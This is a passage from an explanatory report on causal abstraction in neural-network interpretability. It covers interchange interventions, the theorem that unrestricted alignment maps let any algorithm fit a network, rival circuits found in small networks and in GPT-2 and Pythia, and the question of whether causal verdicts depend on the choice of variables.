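To reduce these shifts, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the intended high-level values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to normal without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, alignments trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller shifts can still activate hidden pathways.

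Some experiments deliberately make large changes. Feucht and colleagues had to scale the relevant features up to ten times their usual size to steer Llama's answers about months. They infer that these features alone may not fully override later computation. The steering shows that the features can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they affect it at their usual size.

### Predictions that can't fail

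Before asking which interventions a test should include, we need to ask what counts as an intervention on a high-level variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald discuss this in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Roughly, a model is interventionally valid if it correctly predicts the effects of the actions that count as interventions on its variables.

They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A as it was. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A and tells him to try again. When he finds a way to set B to 5 without changing A, she says this confirms her prediction.

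Sofia would have accepted only a result that agreed with her. If an action counts as an intervention only when it has the effects the model predicts, then every model that fits the undisturbed data is interventionally valid, and no experiment can refute it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions becomes circular in this way if it meets four requirements that each seem desirable. They also describe five rules that avoid the circularity by giving up at least one requirement, so testable claims are still possible.

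Sofia's excuse can't be used for a single activation, but it is tempting for a high-level variable. If we counted a change to the hidden units as "setting B₁" only when the result matched the circuit's prediction, the circuit could never fail a test. Geiger and colleagues' rule isn't circular in this way because it depends on which states the inputs produce, which we can find out before testing any predictions.

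DAS is an intermediate case. It chooses what counts as setting a variable by searching for a rotation that makes the high-level model's predictions correct. But the same rotation has to work for many interventions, and sometimes no rotation does, as in the third layer of the equality network. Testing the rotation on new inputs makes the result harder to dismiss. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that such tests matter more as search methods become more powerful, because a variable might appear only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

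### A test on two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. A middle unit copies X₁, and the output copies the middle unit, so X₂ has no effect on the output. We test the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Our high-level model is a chain of three variables, in which the second copies the first and the third copies the second. We match the first variable to X₂, the second to the middle unit and the third to the output. On both inputs, all three variables have the same values as their counterparts in the network. The two models still agree if we set the middle variable and the middle unit both to 0 or both to 1. The high-level model therefore passes every test we make on the middle variable, although it has the wrong input as the cause. On the input (1, 0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

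A high-level model can give the wrong explanation even if it predicts correctly on every possible input. One could object that if the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the model is a valid abstraction, and perhaps should just come with the condition that X₁ = X₂, since any explanation tested on a limited set of inputs might fail on others. But interpretability researchers want to know how a network arrives at its answers, partly so that they can predict what it will do on new inputs.

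The reply seems right to me about causation. Under the network's equations, changing X₂ to 0 on the input (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, while changing X₁ to 0 changes the output to 0, so the claim that X₂ causes the output is false. The test didn't detect this because it never changed one input without the other.

But changing only one input produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are not among the inputs we started with. A rule against these states would keep us from showing that this claim is false, just as it keeps us from testing the three-gate circuit in the state (1, 1). Whether to allow such states therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is about how the equality network handles its 16 inputs, we can leave out hidden states that none of them produces. If it is about which of two inputs the output depends on, we have to change the inputs separately, even if they always occur together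 in the data.

The same problem can arise with language models. If the recipient is the first person named in every test prompt, "the model detects the recipient" and "the model detects the first name" make the same predictions. To distinguish them, researchers need prompts that name the recipient second, or interventions that change one property without changing the other.

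## Whether any network can be said to run any algorithm

An alignment map determines which activations count as a high-level variable. If the map is powerful enough, almost any algorithm might pass an interchange test, and the claim that the network runs that algorithm would be true but uninformative. Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before researchers looked for algorithms in language models.

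### Rocks, walls and causal structure

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the problem to the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). Putnam argued that any ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple machine that steps through a fixed set of states). Searle's example was a wall, which would count as running a word processor if some pattern in how its molecules move had the same structure as the program.

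Putnam's trick is easy to reproduce with a rock. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second, say r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Other definitions would make the rock match any other sequence of four states.

These definitions cover only what actually happened to the rock, whereas the machine's rules also specify what would have happened if the machine had started in B. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires matching causal structure. On this account, the state of a computation is a list of values, and each value must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. To run the three-gate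 circuit for the equality task, a rock would need one part for B₁ and another for B₂, and changing either would have to reverse the rock's output.

Chalmers's requirement is close to constructive abstraction. But once researchers re-describe a trained network's activations with an alignment map, any coordinate the map defines can count as a "part" of the network. This again raises the problem of whether any network can be said to run any algorithm.

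### Any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any invertible alignment map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. The map can re-describe each layer in any way but can't mix layers. The result covers interchange interventions, including those whose source run itself contains an intervention. The assumptions are:

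1. **Countable inputs.** One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture for language models, when their weights are random and their activations have unlimited precision.
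3. **Reachable answers.** At every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations would make the rest of the network give that answer. A language model with a large vocabulary could have words that it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.
4. **Enough room.** We can give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
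5. **A solved task.** The network gives the right answer on every input.

The hand-built equality network shows why the assumption about lost information matters. Its first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0) on both (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose an algorithm stores a copy of the first item and computes the answer from the copy and the other three items. If we run it on (0, 0, 1, 1) but take the stored copy from (1, 1, 1, 1), the first pair no longer matches and the answer becomes "not alike". In the network, the two inputs have identical activations from the first hidden layer onwards, so swapping activations between them can't change the output. The network therefore doesn't run that algorithm under any invertible map.

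The theorem also applies only to algorithms for the task that the network solves, so it gives no reason to think that a network that compares shapes is also running a word processor.

### How to build the map

The network with tilted axes, which outputs yes only if both of its binary inputs are 1, is small enough to show how the proof works. We found one variable for each input by rotating the network's middle layer. A rival algorithm for the same task computes a variable V, which records whether the inputs match, and outputs yes if they match and x₁ is 1.

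First, we give each hidden state that an input produces a code of two numbers, each of which is enough to identify the input:

| Input | Middle layer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, −0.34) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (1.28, 0.60) | (4, 4) |

We assign the first number of the code to V. This number determines V, because 1 and 4 belong to inputs that match, while 2 and 3 belong to inputs that don't. The other number is left over and preserves everything else about the run, including x₁.

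An interchange intervention takes the first number from one run and the second from another, which can produce 12 mixed codes such as (1, 3). No input produces a mixed code, so we can choose which hidden state each one stands for. For each mixed code, we work out what the rival algorithm would answer and pick an unused hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The code (1, 3) combines "the inputs match" with x₁ = 1, so the answer should be yes. We assign it the hidden state (5, 0), which gives an output of 5 + 0 − 1.8 = 3.2, meaning yes. Two other mixed codes should also give yes, and we assign them (6, 0) and (7, 0). The other nine should give no, and we assign them (−1, 0) through (−9, 0).

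The rival algorithm now has an IIA of 100% over all 16 combinations. We can complete the map by pairing the remaining hidden states and codes in any way that keeps the map invertible.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer. The inputs are countable, but uncountably many hidden states produce each answer, so there are always enough unused states. The leftover coordinate in each layer carries forward the results of earlier interventions.

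The proof relies on activations being real numbers. On a computer, a 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, so a single coordinate can't give each of a million inputs a different code. We would have to spread each variable over several coordinates.

The map in this example is a lookup table that already contains the rival algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call the construction an extreme form of overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

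### What the experiments found

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on the equality task, with each item a list of four random numbers. They then compared three kinds of alignment map: the identity map, which matches variables directly to neurons; linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations; and reversible networks, the most powerful kind, which are neural networks whose input can be recovered exactly from their output.

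With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as it did in the original experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS). With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, both for the three-gate circuit and for an algorithm that stores only whether the first pair matches. So the earlier finding that the variables in these algorithms are available in the first layer but not in the third holds only for linear maps.

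The algorithm that stores a copy of the first item stayed near 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer, with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues give evidence that the reversible network was too small to fit the required map, so this result need not contradict the theorem. When they trained the network on 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on those same interventions, but with 1.28 million it never passed 55%, even on its training data.

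The activations still contained the information about the first item, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs had the same activations, but the network had nearly discarded it. In the third layer, the closest hidden states with the same two match values were about 45 times closer together than the closest states with different values. In the inputs, the ratio was about two. So even these powerful maps didn't make every algorithm fit in practice.

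In a further experiment, the researchers knew in advance which algorithm each network ran. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", where P, Q and R record whether each of three pairs matches. They trained one network to store "P and Q" and "Q and R" in its second layer, and another to store "Q" and "P or R". With linear maps, the algorithm each network had been trained to run scored perfectly in that layer, while the rival scored only about 75% and 65% in the two networks. When the maps were reversible networks, both algorithms scored perfectly or almost perfectly on both networks, which is the clearest sign that a powerful map can hide a real difference between networks.

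### Networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also found high scores in networks that don't solve the task. On the equality task, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights. These experimental results don't follow from the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues got their most striking results with Pythia, a family of small language models. They used prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model has to choose the recipient from the two names. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. With reversible networks as maps, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also align it with the trained models of 31 and 70 million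 parameters, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the untrained ones.

Even with a perfect score here, the algorithm can't be an exact abstraction of the untrained model. Copying a coordinate from a run back into the same run changes nothing, whichever map we use, so the model gives its usual answer. If the model fails the task, that answer is often wrong, while the algorithm's answer is always right. The 100% score therefore holds only for interventions that combine different prompts.

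The likely explanation is that a random network preserves most of the information in its input, and the map does the remaining computation. An eight-layer reversible network could itself compute who the giver is and then find activations that produce the right name. In the largest Pythia model, maps of this size scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

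### Allowing only linear maps

No linear map can make the tilted network run the lookup table. Suppose the base is (1, 1), where the output is 0.08. The lookup table answers no if V comes from (0, 1) or (1, 0), since those inputs don't match, and yes if V comes from (0, 0). With a linear map, the effect of a swap depends linearly on the difference between the two runs, and the difference between (1, 1) and (0, 0) is the sum of the other two differences. If the swaps from (0, 1) and (1, 0) each lower the output by at least 0.08, the swap from (0, 0) must lower it by at least 0.16, so the network answers no where the lookup table answers yes.

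There is also reason to expect linear maps to work in real networks. A layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use information that is stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite findings of linear representations for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and several other tasks.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Feucht and colleagues note that principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and rotation-based DAS all produce linear features. Such tools would rarely find a variable that the model stores nonlinearly.

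Interchange interventions can also work on some of the representations cited as evidence against linear encoding, which weakens that evidence. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the other dimensions, so an intervention can copy a day from one run to another in the usual way.

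The shape matters more when researchers move activations gradually instead of copying them. Slides from *CD3 Hack Friday* (2026) summarise experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues on steering models between neighbouring concepts. Moving activations along the curve shifted the model's answers smoothly through the values in between, but moving them in a straight line through the inside of the curve made the answers jump between concepts that aren't neighbours.

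The small recurrent networks mentioned earlier, in which no linear map separates a symbol's identity from its position, are a better counterexample. A language model trained on the board game Othello may be another. One group reported that it stored the board non-linearly, but later researchers questioned this.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding in the Pythia experiment, because the scores of linear maps rose with the model's performance. But they say they can't justify this intuition formally. They compare the problem to an older one about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe might compute the variable itself instead of finding it, and researchers never agreed on how much complexity to allow. The same worry applies even to linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

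### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A lookup table has no entries for inputs its author never considered, so a natural remedy is to test the map on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with entirely different names in the test data, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100%, and linear maps did reasonably well.

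This is good evidence that the perfect scores in untrained models depended on familiar names, but it comes from one task and one model, and training these maps gave inconsistent results. When the researchers checked five trained versions of the same model, they failed to find a good map for one version that had learned the task, and they suspected they hadn't trained the map well enough.

Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal whether a network uses an algorithm. A powerful map can learn a general rule, not just a lookup table, and then it works on new data of the same kind even if the network itself never used that rule. In the experiments on "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", both algorithms passed when tested on new random numbers. The 80% score in the untrained equality network also came from new inputs. A stricter test would change the kind of input, as the test with new names did.

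Even so, an algorithm that passes any number of tests may still fail the next one. The discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* includes a simple proof. If an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a network on inputs 1 to n, we can define another network that behaves identically on those inputs but has an output on input n + 1 that the algorithm can't match. To rule out such networks, we need assumptions about what trained networks are like.

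Geiger, Harding and Icard report some encouraging evidence from linear maps. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating a causal variable in a model helps predict whether the model will handle variations on a task, such as a switch from dollars to Turkish lira in a question about whether a price falls within a range. The models tended to succeed when they matched the new input to the algorithm they already had.

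### Fixing the map or the blocks in advance

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes choosing the map before the test, so that researchers can't adjust it to produce a good score. The method keeps some of a network's units and replaces each of the others with a constant or a weighted sum of the units it keeps. This gives a smaller network, and the map reads off the activations of the remaining units.

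We can do this with the first example in the report, where y = h₁ + h₂ − 5. The average of h₂ over inputs 1 and 3 is 1, so replacing h₂ with its average gives y = h₁ − 4. The smaller model still outputs no on input 1 and yes on input 3. It also gives the same answers as the original when we swap h₁ between the two runs.

Someone still has to decide which units to keep, and that choice can depend on arbitrary features of the network. If we double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A common method keeps the units whose activations vary most, so this rescaling can change which units it keeps. When Asiaee rescaled networks without changing what they compute, the overlap between the sets of units this method kept fell to about chance level. Scoring units by their effect on the output selected the same ones every time.

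A fixed map also limits the kind of explanation we can get, because the variables in the smaller model are still neurons rather than steps like "the first pair matches". In the extreme case, we could map the network to itself. This always works, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that it isn't very useful.

We could instead fix only which coordinates belong together, and allow any change within each block of coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, assume that we already have a constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block. They prove that every such abstraction remains valid if we re-describe each block separately, in any invertible way, and then reorder the coordinates. They also prove that any re-description that mixes the blocks invalidates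 at least one such abstraction.

Mixing causes trouble even with two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each its own block. Suppose we replace X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and keep X₂ as Y₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now means setting Y₁ to the current value of Y₂, which is no longer an intervention that fixes a variable at a constant. We also need both new variables to recover X₁.

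The result suggests that linearity is the wrong test for which maps to allow, at least once we know the blocks. Cubing a number that has its own block is harmless, even though it is non-linear. Replacing X₁ with X₁ + X₂ is linear, but it mixes blocks and causes the same problem as in the binary example. Linear maps seem to help mainly because they are too weak to compute a new algorithm, rather than because they preserve causal meaning.

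Zaghw and colleagues' theorem starts from a given abstraction, so they don't show how to find the right blocks. Their experiment is also small. They trained 11 autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it) on artificial data and kept the five that reconstructed it accurately. Edits to a block in one of these had nearly the intended effect when transferred to the other four. Joshi and colleagues argue more broadly that causal inference can specify which maps are valid and what data or assumptions are needed to find them.

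### Preferring variables that the network uses

The lookup table seems wrong mainly because the network never uses V. When we change V in the tilted network, 12 of the 16 combinations put the middle layer into states such as (5, 0), which no input produces. With the original rotation, all 16 combinations produce states that also occur on ordinary inputs. We could therefore object to a map if its interventions put the network into states that no input produces.

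The theorem's proof would then fail, because it assigns mixed codes to states that no ordinary run produces. But as we saw when testing abstractions, a strict version of this rule would reject too much, so researchers would have to decide how abnormal a state can be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss other ways to restrict the variables. One is to require them to be natural in some metaphysical sense. Another is to accept only variables that fit an independent theory of what the network represents. They point out that neither restriction follows from interventionism, which is about what we can change and what would happen if we did.

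### Accepting the theorem but not the explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to Sutter and colleagues and accept the theorem's conclusion. If a map gives perfect control over a network in terms of an algorithm's variables, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. They see the proof as a method for achieving that control. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

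Their reason is that we almost always want to predict how a system will respond to new inputs and how it will change with further training, not just understand a fixed set of its answers at one time. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If our explanation is that the child runs the three-gate circuit, we should expect success with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. We couldn't predict this from a lookup table built from shapes and faces, because it has no entries for arrows.

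They also suggest that contrived implementations are hard to find, because even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn the maps. But those networks failed only for the algorithm that copies the first item. Sutter and colleagues found nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms, so difficulty alone won't keep contrived implementations out of interpretability research.

The tilted network is a harder case for this reply. It has four possible inputs and fixed weights, so there are no new inputs or further training to predict. Geiger and colleagues say it is hard to see what more we could demand in such a case than the control a map provides. Yet the rival algorithm seems a worse explanation of the network's answers than the algorithm with one variable for each input. They would attribute this to our usual expectations of a good explanation. The rival may instead seem worse because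 of how we obtained the control. To make the network output yes by changing V, we had to find a hidden state that already produced a yes and label it accordingly. We learned which states produce which answers, but not how the network gets from its inputs to those states.

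## Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Rival algorithms can all fit a network if researchers may use any invertible alignment map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found rivals without such powerful maps, in networks of about ten neurons. They fixed the behaviour to explain, the kind of explanation and the standard of success, then checked whether more than one explanation met the standard. They call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that does.

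### Searching a tiny network exhaustively

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough to search exhaustively. They tried two strategies that researchers also use on larger models.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed and kept those that were right on every input. They then read each neuron as 0 or 1, depending on whether its activation was below or above some cutoff, and looked for a logic gate that matched those readings. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

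The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers tried matching the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms to every possible group of neurons and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). These two algorithms alone had 159 perfect minimal mappings, which have an IIA of 100% and are not included in any broader perfect mapping.

The numbers grew quickly when they trained networks of different sizes on single logic gates:

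| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations with two neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number with five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Under 2% |

The medians leave out networks in which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers skipped the densest circuits.

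Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left the network with less spare capacity, but there was no clear further reduction beyond about four gates. Even untrained networks that happened to compute the right gate had several explanations, so training isn't the source of the multiple explanations.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

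### Which rivals contradict each other

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that definition, explanations can be incompatible without contradicting each other. Their detailed results for another XOR network suggest that many of the rivals are more similar than the counts imply.

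That network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The listed cutoffs imply that one of this circuit's first-layer neurons, a, is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. With a low cutoff, a counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1, while with a high cutoff it counts as 1 only if both are 0. Each cutoff is used in 12 of the 24 interpretations. Both readings are correct, just as a thermometer can show both whether a room is above 20 degrees and whether it is above 30.

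The interpretations conflict about how the rest of the network uses a. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but give a the activation it has on (0, 0). Under the first interpretation on the list, which uses the low cutoff, a still counts as 1, so the output should stay at 1. Under another interpretation, which swaps the roles of a and b and uses the high cutoff, a changes from 0 to 1, so the output should drop to 0. This single interchange intervention would therefore rule out at least one of them.

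Other interpretations give every neuron the same reading on every input and differ only in their gates. The first two on the list both have these readings:

| Input | a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first interpretation, the output is 1 whenever c is 0. In the second, it is 1 only if c is 0 and d is 1. They agree on every input because c and d are never both 0. To make both 0, we could take c's activation from the input (0, 1) and d's from (1, 1). The first interpretation then predicts 1, and the second predicts 0. The whole list consists of six groups of four interpretations that differ only in this way.

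If we rule out states that no input produces, the four interpretations in each group are the same explanation in different words. If we allow such states, we can put the network in them and see which predictions are right. Either way, no unanswerable question remains. The consistency test did not distinguish between these rivals because it uses only ordinary runs. The same weakness may account for much of the 114,230, though this is only one circuit, and its list is unusually short.

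The algorithm-first search does use interventions, and in the same network it left only 12 mappings, for four formulas. One formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether both inputs are 1 or neither is, then negates the result. The second formula uses the same neurons as the first, with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so the 12 mappings amount to six explanations.

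These six still differ in where they place the variables. For example, one places "at least one input is 1" in one first-layer neuron, and another places it in a different neuron. Both mappings passed, so changing either neuron alone affects the output as the formula predicts. The two explanations contradict each other only if we also assume that one of these neurons is the only place where the network represents the variable.

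### Stricter tests and simpler explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example that shows what stricter tests and a preference for simplicity can each achieve. The example is the earlier redundant network with an added input, X, which is 0 or 1. A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

Suppose a network has two interchangeable components, A and B, so that swapping them leaves the network the same. A circuit passes the test if it still gives the right output when we set everything outside it to zero. A alone passes, B alone passes, and so does the pair. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. No general preference for simplicity can break the tie, because A and B are interchangeable.

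If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because A isn't part of it. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both A and B passes this stricter test, and we would have discarded it by preferring smaller circuits.

The surviving circuit contains every hidden unit in the network, so it isn't much of a simplification. We can make it simpler by merging A and B into one variable, which is 1 if either unit is 1. This gives a constructive abstraction with a single intermediate step. We no longer have to say which unit is responsible, and nothing in the network favoured either one.

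If at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding tests can only shorten the list of candidates that pass. In a large network, though, it is hard to know which interventions would distinguish the remaining candidates. The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps also shows that more interchange interventions won't help if we allow such maps.

Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that simplicity alone can decide between rival explanations. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. They think a stricter use of causal abstraction is more promising, because it would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also mention the pragmatic reply that useful explanations may not need to be unique.

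### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many spots that some passed by chance.

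The paper proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, how much each question counts, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error. For IIA, the questions are about the results of interchange interventions, and the average error is 1 minus the IIA.

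Testing more prompts can help if an estimate varies because researchers tested too few, but it can't separate two explanations that would have the same error on every question. To do that, researchers would have to ask different questions or consider fewer kinds of explanation. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one. In the example with A and B, if the only test is whether a circuit works alone, researchers should report that either unit suffices.

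The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. With 100 random networks, the p-value is (k + 1)/101, where k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers.

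Random networks are a useful check against explanations that would fit almost anything. They can't be used to choose between circuits A and B, though, because both would outperform the random networks equally.

### When two interpretations count as the same

To count rival explanations, we need to know when two of them are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this test, a formula is equivalent to the version with 0 and 1 swapped throughout, as long as we may choose which activations count as 1. The interpretations that differ only when c and d are both 0 are equivalent only if we exclude that state. Otherwise, we could build a network that gives the output that one predicts and the other doesn't.

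Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing activations. They make variants of each of two networks by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task. They check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

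They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its items. Networks running the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore detected both fine and broad differences between algorithms without being given descriptions of them.

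Sun and Toneva also compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva relied on those circuits to decide which components they could safely alter. If a model has several equally good circuits, a component that is irrelevant to one may be essential to another.

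### Rival circuits in language models

By common standards, language models do have several good circuits for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could choose between the two names with every other connection set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. The researchers found similar pairs for other tasks. They also found that the circuits produced by other methods varied with arbitrary choices, such as the order in which a method examines attention heads.

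They also argue mathematically that rival explanations should be expected. If connections roughly add up their contributions to an answer, different sets of connections can have the same total, just as 1 and 4 add up to the same as 2 and 3. A large model has so many possible sets that some will nearly match, and small differences don't matter if the right answer is far enough ahead of the others.

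The two GPT-2 circuits may not be independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. The second circuit may depend on the 96 connections it shared with the first, or the model's other remaining connections may interfere with it.

Another of their results suggests a common core. They found 20 circuits containing 7,382 different connections in total, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Those 11 alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time. Just three of them, forming a path from the input through one MLP and one attention head to the output, gave it 86.7% of the time.

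Chen and colleagues reply that the model can do without any single connection in this path. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because removing one connection should break a single path as completely as removing two. When they excluded all three connections from the search, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could find one for each order of the names. So the path may matter mainly because it works for both orders.

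*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how far explanations of this behaviour depend on the analyst's choices. Mahale varied seven settings, including the type of ablation, the measure of success and the size cutoff. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominated and how many components the circuit involved. Among the 7,561 combinations of settings that produced a circuit, two chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

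Some of this disagreement arises because the analysts in Mahale's comparison do not all apply the same standard of success. Using one measure of success reduced the figure to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduced it to 27.1%. Many of the circuits also work badly. About a third have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits are right only about half the time. Mahale also found that pairs of circuits were hardly more likely than chance to succeed on the same prompts, and concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable. This is convincing for the weak circuits, but the largest ones are right about 95% of the time and agree on most prompts, so their differences concern a few errors.

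In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the beginning of that sequence again, and has to copy the word that came next. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, keeping the discovery method and the standard of success the same and varying only how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for words of similar frequency shared about 39% of their connections, compared with about 37% for words of different frequency.

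These structural differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped activations between common and rare words without changing the result. As a check, they trained small models to follow two rules using different components, and the same procedure detected that difference.

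Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods can pick different members of a family of interchangeable circuits. But the circuits are not perfect substitutes. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits found with rarer words were larger and tended to contain the connections in the others, so the smaller circuits may be missing part of a shared mechanism. The study didn't look for differences between positions in the text or between features within a component, where distinct mechanisms could still exist.

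## Whether there is a fact of the matter: the positions and the argument between them

Changing the variables can reverse the verdict on what caused an output, and rival explanations of one network can pass the same tests. One might conclude that there is no fact about what caused the output, only a choice between descriptions. The argument goes as follows:

1. A verdict on what caused an output needs a set of variables.
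2. The network does not determine which set to use.
3. Different admissible sets give conflicting verdicts.
4. So no verdict is independent of our choice of variables.

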